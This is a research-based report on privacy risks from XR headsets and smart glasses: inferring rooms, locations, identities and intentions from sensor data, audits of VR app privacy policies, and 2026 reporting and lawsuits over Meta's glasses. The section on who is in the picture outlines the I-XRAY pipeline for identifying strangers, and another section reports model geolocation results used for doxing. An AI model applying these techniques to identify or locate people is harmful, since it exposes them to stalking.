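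Newer work recognises rooms from even less data. *Indoor Space Authentication by ISS-based Keypoint Extraction from 3D Point Clouds* (Yamada, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people who have lost their devices recover an account by scanning a room they registered earlier. The software keeps only about 2% of the points in a scan, mainly corners and edges of furniture, and checks how well these line up with the stored points. Plain walls are less useful because many rooms are rectangular. In one example, an older method gave two different rooms a similarity score of 0.66, while the new method gave them 0.12.

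The researchers tested the software on 100 pairs of iPad Pro scans, half showing the same room twice and half showing different rooms. It sorted all the pairs correctly with 2% of the points and 93% of them with 1%. But the test included only 50 pairs of different rooms, so even with no false matches, the true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a search through 10,000 homes would return hundreds of wrong ones, so the test does not show that the software could find one home among many. The researchers also did not test what happens after someone moves the furniture.

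Yamada and colleagues present the sparse points as better for privacy because they hide details that a fuller scan shows, such as the curved outline of a bathtub. This protects someone whose stored map leaks, but whoever holds the points can still recognise the room, since the points are made for that purpose.

Maps that a device keeps up to date could also reveal habits. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues that a stored model of a home can expose routines and the locations of objects even if nobody keeps any video. It recommends rules on who owns and can access these models in shared homes and workplaces, where one person's headset also maps other people's belongings.

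### Where someone took a picture

A vision-language model can estimate where someone took a photo, even if the file contains no location data, by combining clues in the picture with what it learned in training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) prompts the model to rely on concrete evidence such as landmarks, text, architecture, road signs, vegetation and terrain, and then choose the single most likely location.

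*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on 50 real-world photos of people and their surroundings. The model placed 60% of them within a mile of the true location, using clues such as street layout and front yard design. OpenAI has since replaced o3 with stronger models, which can probably do at least as well. The sample was small, however, and the photos were chosen because they showed a realistic privacy risk.

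The accuracy of location guesses means little without the distance that counts as correct. *VeilLens* (2026) counts a guess as correct at block level if it is within half a kilometre, at street level within one kilometre, at city level within 10 and at regional level within 100. It treats any guess within 10 kilometres as a privacy failure. That may be too strict for smart glasses, because the assistant's provider can often tell the wearer's city from their internet connection. Finding the right block matters more, since it could lead a stranger to someone's home.

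Test photos may also be easier to locate than the pictures that glasses take. The *VeilLens* tests use street scenes, including 200 photos taken near 20 large cities, and a street offers far more clues than a close-up of a plant on a kitchen counter. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports another problem, "photographer leakage", that changes which geolocation systems rank highest. The term suggests that a system can score well by recognising traces of the person who took a photo, which would not help it with pictures from someone new.

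### Who is in the picture

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that used smart glasses and existing services to identify strangers. A pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to Instagram, and software on a computer detected faces in the stream. It sent each face to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face on the web. A language model then read the pages where those pictures appeared and extracted a likely name. The software looked up that name in a people-search database, which could supply a home address and phone number, and sent the results to the wearer's phone.

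The glasses only supplied the video, while the identification relied on pictures and records that were already online. A phone could have done the same job, but people are more likely to notice a stranger pointing a phone at them. The students did not release their software. Their demonstration video shows that the method can work but not how often it fails. It would fail for people whose pictures are not on the public web or who have opted out of the search services. A wrong match is also a danger, because the wearer would get a different person's real name and address.

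Yuan and colleagues note that some visual sensors in smart glasses support face recognition and can generate a virtual contact card, which would remind the wearer who someone is. Meta has also developed face-recognition code for its glasses but has not released it. How much such a feature can reveal depends mainly on which faces it compares, so a card for a colleague who agreed to it carries much less risk than a search of the whole web.

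### What gaze adds to video

Video shows everything in front of the wearer, and gaze data shows which part of it the wearer was attending to. *In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how much gaze data helps a model understand what someone is doing. Its test, EgoGazeVQA, has 1,757 multiple-choice questions about 913 short first-person videos, mostly of cooking. The questions cover where things were relative to the wearer's gaze, what the wearer looked at next, and why the wearer did something. Each has five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

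The researchers gave the models gaze data as coordinates in the text, as a red circle on each frame, or as a heat map of where the wearer had looked over time. The table shows each model's average accuracy without gaze data and with the method that worked best for it.

| Model | Video only | Video and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0% | 58.8% |
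| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 54.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 51.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.7% | 53.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 35.9% | 53.7% |

Gaze data improved every model's score, but by only 2 to 6 percentage points for six of the seven. People scored 83.8%. Without gaze data, six of the seven models still answered 70% to 79% of "why" questions correctly, probably because an action often suggests the reason for it. Someone who opens a recipe book, for example, is probably about to cook. The models are older and mostly small, so current ones may infer more from the same data.

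The test is a weak measure of whether a model can read someone's intentions. Peng and colleagues used a model from the Qwen2.5-VL family to write the questions and answers from the video and gaze data, and human reviewers then checked them. Nobody asked the wearers what they had been thinking. In one example, the wearer switches from an ordinary wrench to an Allen wrench, and the listed answer is that a nearby bicycle had distracted them. That is a guess about the wearer's state of mind, but the test counts it as correct. The Qwen2.5-VL models may also have had an advantage on the test, since one of them wrote the questions and answers.

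*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses gaze to find out what a reader struggles with. Participants wore Meta's Aria research glasses, which have an outward-facing camera and two eye-tracking cameras. Every half second, the system sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the current view, with a red dot at the point of gaze, and an enlarged picture of the area around the dot. The model named the word or object the wearer was looking at. After the wearer finished a passage, the model reviewed the full list and picked out moments of likely difficulty, such as a word the reader kept returning to. A voice assistant then offered help with them.

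The experiment compared this assistant with one that had only the text of the passage. The 36 people in the analysis used both while reading about inflation and plate tectonics. They rated the gaze-based assessment of their reading as significantly more accurate and personal. With the gaze-based assistant, they also remembered significantly more of the passage and needed fewer words to get help. Some of its interpretations were wrong, which participants found a problem. Danry and colleagues note that the same eye movement can mean confusion, curiosity or simply checking something, and they instructed the assistant to confirm its guesses with the reader.

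The memory improvement is stronger evidence than the accuracy ratings that the system detected something real, because the researchers tested memory with questions about the passage. Readers rated the assessment's accuracy after seeing it, and people may accept a plausible description of how they read. The study covered short passages in a controlled setting, so it does not show that the glasses could detect difficulty in everyday life.

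The assistant in the study was helpful because it kept a timed list of what the reader looked at, with notes on what they seemed not to understand. A teacher could use such a list to explain a difficult term, but an employer could use it to rank trainees, and a bank could use it to learn which clause of a loan agreement had confused a customer. The assistant asked the reader whether its guess was right, which an employer or bank would not have to do.

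Camera glasses without an eye tracker, such as the Ray-Ban Meta, cannot produce this record. The risk is greater on devices that have both outward-facing and eye-tracking cameras, and it depends on whether one app can use both.

### What apps can get from the cameras

For years, Quest apps could not use the headset's cameras directly. Meta first let developers experiment with camera access in private projects, then let them publish such apps in its store, according to Road to VR's *Quest Devs Can Now Publish Apps That Use the Headset's Cameras*. Meta says apps on the Quest 3 and 3S can now read the left and right front cameras. The wearer has to grant two permissions, one from Android and one from Meta's Horizon OS, according to Meta's May 2026 developer guide. The app then receives ordinary video frames, which it can analyze with any model its developer chooses. The EgoPrivacy, geolocation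 and face-search methods all start from frames like these.

Room data has a separate permission. According to Meta's *Spatial Data Permission*, an app can query all the spatial data on the device once the wearer agrees. A wearer who wants to play a game in the living room may therefore also be sharing a map of the bedroom, if the headset has stored one. Meta divides spatial data into labelled scenes, meshes, depth and point clouds, and the Quest 3 offers all four. *LocIn* assumed that apps got the map along with camera access, so the separate permission gives wearers more control than the paper expected. But an app with camera frames and depth data can still build its own map, as the *SemanticXR* prototype did.

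Apple withholds the Vision Pro's main camera from consumer apps. Only apps for businesses can use it, and their developers need a special entitlement and a licence file from Apple. Companies distribute these apps privately, not through the App Store, as UploadVR reported when Apple announced the scheme. Consumer apps can still request data about the surroundings. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) describes categories for room mapping and scene meshes in Apple's privacy labels for Vision Pro apps.

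Before launch, UploadVR expected camera code written for the Quest to work on Android XR, the Galaxy XR's operating system, with only a different permission request. If that is right, Samsung's Galaxy XR is the main headset on which a consumer app could combine the outward view with the wearer's gaze, because Google also lets apps request eye tracking. The Quest 3 gives apps access to its cameras but has no eye tracker. The Vision Pro has both kinds of camera but gives App Store apps neither the main camera's frames nor continuous gaze data. A Galaxy XR app with both permissions, perhaps one that answers questions about whatever the wearer is looking at, would receive the same two inputs that Danry and colleagues used to find out what readers did not understand.

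## Do privacy policies and permission prompts tell wearers about these inferences?

Wearers can learn what an app does with gaze, movement or camera data from its privacy policy and the headset's permission prompts. Both mostly describe the data a company collects and contain little about what it could infer from that data. *VPVET* (Zhan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which 91% of users accepted privacy policies without reading them. But journalists, regulators and researchers do read the policies, so their accuracy still matters.

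### Matching a policy to an app

Researchers check a privacy policy by comparing the data the developer says it collects with the data the app handles. Software searches the policy for sentences such as "we may collect your email address" and records who collects what. It then looks for the same data in the app's network traffic or code.

In *OVRSEEN*, Trimananda, Le and colleagues (2021) analyzed the network traffic of 140 popular Quest 2 apps. They modified the apps so that they could decrypt the traffic, used each app by hand for seven minutes and captured what it sent over the internet. They searched the traffic for 21 types of data, such as email addresses, device serial numbers and the size of the play area, and found 1,135 data flows, each a combination of an app, a type of data and a recipient. Software then looked for a statement in the app's policy that matched each flow.

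| Result of the search | Meaning | Data flows |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The policy names the data and the recipient | 50 |
| Vague | The policy covers the flow only in broader terms, such as "personal information" for an email address | 309 |
| Omitted | The policy does not mention the flow, or there is no policy | 752 |
| Ambiguous or incorrect | The policy contradicts itself or denies the collection | 24 |

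In later audits, researchers unpacked each app's installation file and looked for functions that return data such as eye tracking. This is quicker than playing every game, so an audit can include more apps, but some of the code may never run. Network traffic shows what data left the headset, but only while the researchers were testing. Neither method shows what a developer does with the data on its own servers.

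### What the audits found

Trimananda and colleagues counted clear and vague matches as consistent with the policy and the rest as inconsistent. By this measure, 68% of the data flows were inconsistent, which they round to about 70%. One reason was that 38 of the 140 apps had no valid policy in English. The software also made mistakes. When the researchers checked the flows from apps with policies, only 77% of those it had marked as inconsistent really were.

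When the researchers also searched the policies of Oculus and Unity, whose game engine many of the apps used, the share of consistent flows rose sharply to 74%. Most of the flows were therefore disclosed somewhere, but a player would have had trouble finding the disclosures. Of the 102 apps with policies, 81 did not refer to the policies of other companies whose software they contained. A player would have had to know that a game was made with Unity before looking up what Unity received.

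These figures are dated, because the researchers recorded the traffic in March and April 2021, before Facebook began testing advertisements inside Oculus headsets. Most of the flows (69%) contained details of the device and its software, which trackers can combine to recognise a headset. Only 101 flows contained data specific to VR, such as movement, the play area or the distance between the wearer's pupils. Disclosure was worst for these flows, only 18 of which were consistent with the app's policy.

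*An Empirical Study on Oculus Virtual Reality Applications* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) examined the code of 500 popular apps from the Oculus store and SideQuest, an independent store for Quest apps. It found that 276 had no privacy policy. Of the 224 that did, 136 contained functions for tracking the hands, body, eyes or face that the policy did not mention. The unmentioned functions included hand tracking in 134 of those apps.

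The 136 apps did not necessarily collect this data. Guo and colleagues found only 41 apps that formally requested permission for it without mentioning it in their policies. The researchers see a risk that apps collect tracking data without permission. Another possible explanation is that some of the functions came with Meta's developer toolkit and never ran. Guo and colleagues also note that eye and face tracking may need a more advanced headset than the Quest 2 they used.

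Zhan and colleagues assembled the largest collection, covering 11,923 apps from ten platforms, and found valid privacy policies for only 3,521 (29.5%). Whether an app had a policy depended mostly on its platform's rules. Meta required one, so nearly every app in its own stores had a policy, compared with 17.6% on SteamVR and 8.4% on SideQuest. The researchers collected most of this material in September and October 2022.

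They later compared code with policies for free apps available on the Quest. Their main result is that 78% of the apps were inconsistent, but this figure appears to include 810 apps with no policy. Of the 286 apps that had one, 45 (15.7%) handled at least one type of data that the policy did not cover, and 244 (85.3%) handled at least one type that the policy covered only in broad terms. Policies were vague about the distance between the pupils for all six apps whose code handled it, and about eye tracking for five of the six apps that handled it.

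To measure vagueness, the researchers arranged 107 types of data in a tree, with general terms such as "health information" above specific ones such as "workout data". They then counted how many types each policy might cover without naming them. The median was 99, because a single broad phrase can cover almost the whole tree. Of the policies' 8,408 statements about third parties, 93.5% did not name the company. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Meta may have encouraged vagueness by telling developers in its guidance that they did not need to list each item of data and could refer to it "in abstract".

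Some policies were too broad. The Emirates VR Experience, which shows people around an aircraft cabin, linked to the airline's general policy, which covers data on medical conditions and religion. A wearer who read it could not tell whether the VR app collected either. The researchers compared about 2,000 apps with similar ones, and 85.1% listed at least one type of data that most similar apps did not. A developer can avoid omissions by listing nearly every type of data, but the wearer then learns almost nothing about the app.

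In the most recent of the four audits, *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,565 apps from the stores run by Meta, Pico, HTC, Microsoft and Sony. About 30% of the policies they found were uninformative, and almost a third were not specific to the VR app. On Pico's store, 31.9% of the links inside policies did not work.

Yan and colleagues could examine the code of only 802 free apps, 365 from Meta's store and 437 from Pico's. They report that 17.5% of the Meta apps and 18.3% of the Pico apps read body, hand, eye or face data without declaring it properly. The Meta figure represents 64 cases, which seems to be the total across the four data types. If so, an app that failed to declare two types was counted twice, and the true share of apps is lower.

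The percentages for all apps include many that used none of this data, so they don't show how rare proper disclosure was among those that did. Depending on the type of data, 2.7% to 6.0% of the Meta-store apps built with Unity read it, and only 10% to 22% of those declared it correctly. The numbers are small (9 to 20 apps per type). The software could also be wrong, and when the researchers checked 20 policies by hand, they found mistakes in three. They examined only English policies, although many Pico developers publish theirs in Chinese.

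The 68% figure from 2021 and the figure of about 18% from 2025 measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that developers have become more honest. The 2021 figure is a share of data flows, most of them device details, while the 2025 figure is a share of apps and covers only four kinds of tracking data. The two audits also chose their apps differently. Together they show that undisclosed or vaguely disclosed tracking data was common among free apps. Only the 2021 audit tested paid games, which make up a large part of Meta's store.

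### Collection is disclosed, inference is not checked

Zhan and colleagues use an invented example to explain why policies matter. Riley plays a VR maze game for 20 minutes, and the game records 2 million data points about her movements. An insurance company buys the data and refuses her life insurance because her movements resemble early dementia. It also refuses her sister, since dementia tends to run in families.

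None of the four audits could have detected the insurer's conclusion about dementia, because the insurer draws it later on its own computers and it never appears in the game's code or traffic. If the game's policy stated that the developer collects body movements and sells them to insurers, the audit software would have found a clear match. Her sister never used the headset, so she would not have been shown any policy or prompt.

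Zhan and colleagues found that the policies of 79 apps, including the meditation app Calm, mentioned "health information" without explaining it. The term could mean a weight the user typed in or an illness a model inferred from the user's movements. An audit that checks for types of data treats these as the same, although a wearer would probably object much more to the second.

Yan and colleagues included one inference, "emotion detection", in their list of search terms. If a policy mentioned it, their software counted the developer as having declared face data. They did not test whether developers who read face data also infer emotions and disclose it.

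Trimananda and colleagues came closest to the question by examining why companies collected the data. They used software to assign purposes to the consistently disclosed data flows, based on the wording of the policies. Of the 370 pairs of flow and purpose, 69% involved purposes unrelated to the app's main functions, such as advertising, analytics and marketing. Movement, play area and field of view appeared mainly under advertising. This suggests that some companies wanted the data to learn about users, but the "advertising" category does not show whether they were estimating a user's age, income or fear of heights.

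Auditors could check part of this themselves by searching policies for statements about profiling and looking for trained models inside an app's installation file. This would reveal some conclusions that apps draw on the headset. To learn about conclusions drawn on servers, auditors would need the company's cooperation or a legal power to inspect it.

### Reading Meta's eye-tracking notice

Meta's notice for the Quest Pro, in effect since 5 September 2025, is much more specific than most of the policies in the audits, but it still leaves a lot open. It lists three uses for the gaze data computed from eye images: moving the avatar's eyes and face, sharpening the image where the wearer is looking, and interacting with virtual content.

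The table lists questions that a wearer might have after reading about the experiments on gaze.

| Question | Meta's answer in the notice |
|---|---|
| Can an app get pictures of my eyes? | No, the headset processes and deletes them |
| Can an app get my calibration data? | No, even if the wearer allows eye tracking |
| Can an app follow where I look? | Yes, in real time while the wearer is using it, if the wearer agrees |
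| Can an app keep a record of what I looked at? | The app developer's own policy decides |
| Can Meta use my gaze to work out what interests me? | No direct answer |
| Can anyone estimate my age, health or sexual orientation from my gaze? | No answer |
| Can anyone recognise me by my gaze on another account? | No answer |

The refusal to share calibration data protects wearers, because the eye measurements taken during calibration made people much easier to recognise in the experiment by Lohr and colleagues.

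Meta is less clear about its own use of gaze data. If the wearer chooses to share additional data, Meta collects more information about how they use the headset, "including eye tracking", to personalise their experience. It does not explain what "personalise" means. The term could cover adjusting a menu to someone's habits or recommending games based on what held their attention. The notice neither mentions inferring interests nor rules it out. Meta also refers to its broader privacy policy, which may contain other uses or limits.

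For other companies' apps, the notice refers wearers to Meta's Developer Data Use Policy, which lists the purposes for which developers may use gaze data, and to the developer's own privacy policy. Because Meta does not control what developers do with the data, it advises wearers to give access only to apps they trust. Wearers then have to judge the developer from the same kind of policy that the audits found vague or incomplete.

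The notice also covers people who borrow a headset. If the owner has turned eye tracking on, the headset may process a guest's eye data unless the guest turns the feature off. Meta permits this only if the guest has already enabled the feature through their own account or the owner is their legal representative. When friends take turns with a headset, few owners are likely to check whether each guest has enabled eye tracking.

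None of this shows that Meta infers anything sensitive from gaze. This notice covers a discontinued headset, but Meta will need to decide how much more to tell buyers of its eye-tracked VR Glasses. Meta's notice on voice recordings, described earlier, also leaves out inferences.

### What wearers notice on a Quest

Permission prompts reach more people than privacy policies do, because an app can't get certain data until the wearer responds to a prompt. *More Modalities, More Problems* (Radway, Soto and colleagues, 2026) examines which data triggers a prompt on the Quest 2 and what people understand when they see one.

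The Quest's operating system is based on Android, so apps must ask the wearer before first using a "dangerous" permission, such as microphone access, but receive "normal" permissions automatically. Meta classifies hand tracking as normal and controls it with a single setting for all apps, so a wearer who turns it on for one game cannot refuse it to any other app that uses it.

The same switch controls body tracking. Meta originally classified the body-tracking permission as dangerous but later lowered it to normal, and according to its documentation, an app can now track the body without asking the wearer. An app needs no system permission for head tracking while it is open. Meta therefore asks for consent in each app for the microphone and, on the Quest Pro, for eye tracking, but not for the head and hand movements that Nair and colleagues used to identify *Beat Saber* players.

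Radway and colleagues then had 23 people use a Quest 2 in a laboratory between October and December 2024. To avoid influencing participants, the researchers told them it was a general study of VR. They each used five apps for three to five minutes per app. The Beat Saber demo asked for no permissions, while YouTube VR and the design app Arkio asked for microphone access. MoveFast, a rhythm game, required participants to turn on hand tracking in the settings. Once it was on, Richie's Plank Experience, a game about walking a plank at the top of a skyscraper, could track their hands without asking.

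Most participants understood the prompts themselves. Everyone recognised the microphone request, and nearly all realised that the hand-tracking switch applied to every app, mainly because it was in the headset's settings. About half found the single switch convenient, and about half saw it as a loss of privacy.

Participants were much less aware of tracking that was not part of the game. Nearly all mentioned data they had deliberately produced, such as punches in MoveFast, but only a few mentioned that the headset also tracks people when they are not doing anything in particular. Most listed hand data for MoveFast, but fewer than half as many listed it for Richie's Plank, even though they could see their virtual hands in both. Similarly, many remembered the microphone for Arkio, where people talk in meetings, but only half as many did for YouTube VR, where they had used it for a search.

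Participants also held mistaken beliefs about how the headset worked. When asked how it tracked their hands, one guessed echolocation and another wondered whether it worked through their eyeballs. The headset uses its outward-facing cameras. Many believed that an app could use the microphone only when they pressed a button, but an app with permission can use it whenever the app is open. Someone might therefore let YouTube VR use the microphone for a search request without realising that the permission also allows it to pick up a conversation during the video, whether or not it does so.

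The participants were all under 30, most were probably students, and only four had much experience of VR, so the results may describe new users better than experienced ones. All four experienced participants saw a privacy difference between hand tracking and a mouse, compared with just over half of the others, but four people are too few to show that experience was the reason. People might also take more care with their own headsets and accounts than in a laboratory. Because the Quest 2 has no eye tracker, the study did not test whether people understand permission prompts for gaze data.

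Radway and colleagues recommend showing the camera view while people learn to use hand tracking, so they can see how it works, and exploring separate controls for each app. With separate controls, though, hand tracking could suddenly stop working when someone switches apps. These changes would help people notice what a headset collects, but people would still need to be told that an app could use the hand data to estimate, for instance, their gender or fitness, as Jarin and colleagues attempted.

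### What developers know about their own apps

Developers write the policies and choose which data to request, so wearers depend on what developers know. In *From Perception to Protection*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 professional XR developers. When first asked which sensitive data their apps used, the developers named an average of 2.1 XR-specific types. After seeing a list of nine types, including motion, voice, spatial and eye-tracking data, with examples of what each could reveal, they identified an average of 4.8 in their own apps.

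Some of this increase probably came from the list itself, since people remember more when given examples and may label more things sensitive when a researcher has just done so. But the explanation also seems to have changed minds, as one developer remarked that "some data that seems pretty harmless is actually a lot more potent". Only 23 of the 412 qualified developers the researchers contacted took part, so those interviewed may have been more interested in security and privacy than most.

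Even after seeing the examples, some developers did not consider motion data very sensitive. One thought it would mostly reveal that a player had hit a wall with a controller. Others rated data as less sensitive because their app needed it, but hand movements are just as revealing when an app needs them. Several also assumed that an app is safe if it runs only on the headset. A developer with these beliefs could write a privacy policy that seems complete to them but omits the data with the most revealing uses.

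Developers also rely on software kits from other companies, and some admitted people in their field use them without knowing what they contain. This helps explain why earlier audits found disclosures missing. When Trimananda and colleagues told the developers of the 140 apps in their study about the problems they found, 24 replied. Several said they had neither the training nor the tools to keep their policies consistent with their apps.

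Of the 23 developers Cai and colleagues interviewed, 12 were unaware of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, and 14 were unaware of California's equivalent. One developer was reluctant to tell players about motion tracking because it "kind of ruins the magic".

An app store could catch some of these omissions before release. Of the 14 interviewees who had published on Meta's platform, four said their apps had received no detailed security and privacy review, and five wanted Meta to make its reviews more rigorous. Four of the six who had published with Apple considered its policies adequate. These groups are too small to compare the two companies reliably. A stricter review could compare an app's code with its policy, as the audits did. To cover inferences as well, the store would have to ask developers what they infer from the data and find a way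 to check their answers.

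## What has happened to recordings from products already on sale?

In 2026, journalists, security researchers and lawyers published evidence and allegations about what Meta did with recordings from its camera glasses. Meta reported selling around 7 million pairs in 2025, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*.

The evidence ranges from Meta's own announcements to claims that no court has tested:

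| Matter | Products | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors viewed intimate footage | Ray-Ban Meta, Ray-Ban Display and Oakley Meta glasses | Journalists reported it from interviews with workers, and Meta's terms allow human review |
| Recording without the wake phrase | Meta's AI glasses | An owner alleges it in court |
| Face-recognition code | The phone app for Meta's glasses | Outside researchers found the code, which Meta had not switched on for customers |
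| Continuous recording | Prototype glasses, not on sale | Journalists reported it from unnamed sources |
| Use of AI conversations to choose advertisements | Meta's AI assistant, including on its glasses | Meta announced it |

### Contractors who watched footage from Meta's glasses

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing company that Meta paid to help train its AI systems, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*. The reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees who worked as data annotators, drawing boxes around the objects in an image and labelling them so that a model could learn to recognise similar objects.

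The workers mostly labelled ordinary things, such as plants and vehicles. But they also described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and some footage showed banking information. Business Standard (2026) quotes one worker as saying of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

Photos and videos taken with Meta's AI glasses stay private unless the wearer shares them, but contractors may sometimes review material shared with the AI assistant, according to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Fortune*). Asking the assistant about something in view counts as sharing, because the glasses send a picture along with the question.

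A wearer can also send a picture by accident. An update made an ordinary question such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" enough to trigger the camera. According to UploadVR, this made unintended pictures far more likely, because the glasses sometimes detect "Hey Meta" when nobody has said it. Someone chatting while getting dressed could take a picture without noticing. In the US and Canada, wearers can also use Live AI, a continuous conversation with the assistant that can include video clips.

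The number of intimate clips that began with a false activation is unknown. Some wearers may have asked the assistant a question on purpose and forgotten what else was in view.

Reports differ on what wearers had agreed to. According to Fortune (2026), the footage came from people who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder reports that the assistant processes speech, text, images and sometimes video automatically, that Meta can share this data with third parties, and that users can't turn the processing off. Both reports could be correct, because wearers might be unable to stop the assistant from processing a picture to answer a question but still be able to choose whether the picture is used for training. Neither report establishes that Sama received pictures only from people who had opted in.

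Meta's terms for its AI services tell users that the company will review their interactions in some cases, but its advertising emphasized privacy, claiming that Meta had built the glasses "with your privacy in mind". A buyer who read only the product page would have had little reason to expect that a person in Nairobi might see recordings made in their bathroom.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a filter removes identifying information before contractors see the material. The workers' descriptions of bank details suggest that the filter missed some. More than 30 interviews are strong evidence that intimate footage reached Sama, but not of how common it was, because annotators would remember a naked person much longer than the hundreds of plants they labelled that week.

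Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to a BBC report relayed at the end of April by Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Human review may have continued, since Quiroz-Gutierrez still described review by contractors as current practice in July.

### The lawsuit over training data and bystanders

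In March 2026, plaintiffs sued Meta in federal court in California. Relying on the Swedish reporting, they argued that Meta had sold the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while hiding that people reviewed the recordings. They also alleged that some Sama workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's attempts to anonymise the footage.

Hong (2026) reports in *'Feeding the beast'* that on 31 August the plaintiffs extended the case to bystanders who appeared in recordings but had never bought or worn the glasses. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* describes the plaintiffs as dozens of consumers who accuse Meta of secretly storing private videos to train its models. Meta told *Fortune* that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them.

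Bystanders never accepted Meta's terms, so the bystander claim doesn't depend on whether those terms were clear enough. Meta's main protection for bystanders is a light on the frame that comes on while the camera is recording. The plaintiffs argue that the light gives people too little information. Someone who sees it and agrees to be in a friend's video has not agreed to let Meta store the video, train a model on it and show it to workers overseas.

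The argument is strong on what bystanders know, but proving who was affected will be harder. A wearer can look up their own requests in an account, while someone who walked past the glasses in a café has no account to check and may never learn that the recording exists. In Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg write that the proposed class raises the question of whether privacy laws and product disclosures adequately protect people who don't use the product.

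Press coverage doesn't make clear how many separate cases there are. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) puts the number at "a handful" and cites a September *Los Angeles Times* report that more than 70 users were suing over intimate footage shown to reviewers. That may be the expanded March case, which also has dozens of plaintiffs. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026), published in an insurance trade magazine, describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping claims with the argument that the glasses are a defective product. It also notes that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI. Makers of such glasses may therefore have to pay more of any damages themselves.

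If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, those documents could show figures journalists have been unable to get, such as how many clips reviewers saw and how many came from accidental activations.

### The lawsuit over the wake phrase

A second case, *Subia v. Meta Platforms*, became public in October 2026. An owner of Meta's glasses alleges that they recorded several of his conversations when he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. He wants to represent other Californian buyers and seeks $5,000 per violation under the state's wiretapping law. The court had not certified a class by late November, so nobody else could claim anything yet, according to Levine's *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (2026). Meta says the issue has been resolved.

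Meta's reply suggests that there was something to fix, but the company did not say how many glasses were affected, how long the problem lasted or what happened to the audio. A model that listens for a short phrase will sometimes detect it by mistake, and Meta's privacy notice for Quest headsets has a deletion rule for accidental activations, so the company expects them on those devices. A fault of that kind would explain the owner's account without deliberate eavesdropping. The person whose conversation ended up on a server may care less about the cause than about whether anyone listened to the recording.

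The plaintiffs in the first case object to what Meta did with recordings after receiving them, whereas the alleged wrong in *Subia* is the recording itself. Better disclosure of human review would therefore address part of the first complaint but not the one in *Subia*.

### The senators' letter

On 28 October 2026, Democratic Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Meta about its glasses, calling the product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). They asked for an answer by 25 November. No reply appears to have been reported by early December. Companies are not legally required to answer letters from individual senators, unlike committee subpoenas.

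The senators said it may be reasonable for a person to look at a picture to provide a service that the person in it knowingly requested, but that showing strangers' intimate moments to workers in order to train AI is quite different. They asked what imagery Meta uses for training, whether it had assessed the glasses' potential for voyeurism, and whether people can have biometric and other data about them deleted (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*).

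Much of the letter is about the conduct of wearers rather than Meta. It cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media into men who filmed massage parlour workers with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, solicited them for sex and posted the videos on Instagram. Cole also describes a BBC report about a woman whose phone number appeared with a video a wearer had taken of her. She received a flood of calls, and men who had seen the video stalked her at work.

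Some owners disable the recording light to film people secretly. In July 2026, Meta announced that its second-generation glasses would shut off the camera if they detected that someone had tampered with the light or destroyed it. The glasses already shut off the camera when something covered the light. Meta also said it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offered to disable the light. These measures make secret filming harder, but people who don't recognise the light, or can't see it in daylight, still have no warning.

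### NameTag, the face-recognition code

In February 2026, *The New York Times* reported on an internal Meta memo about adding face recognition to the company's glasses. Engineers had considered two versions of the feature, which they called Name Tag. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other would cover more people, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). In March, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged Meta to abandon the plan.

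On 4 June, WIRED reported that the face-recognition code was already in the Meta AI app, which owners of Ray-Ban and Oakley Meta glasses use on their phones. Android Authority's *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) explains that core parts had been there since January, including three AI models. The first detects a face in a picture, the second crops it, and the third converts it into a faceprint, which is biometric data that software can compare with faceprints stored on the phone. When two matched, the app would have alerted the wearer. A version from May called the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met".

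Two outside analyses support the report. A security researcher who publishes as Buchodi examined version 273.0.0.21 of the Android app and described a complete but dormant face-recognition system, according to Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded more than 50 million times* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, confirmed the findings by examining the code without running it (static analysis). This method shows what the app could have done if Meta had activated the feature, but not whether Meta employees used it in tests.

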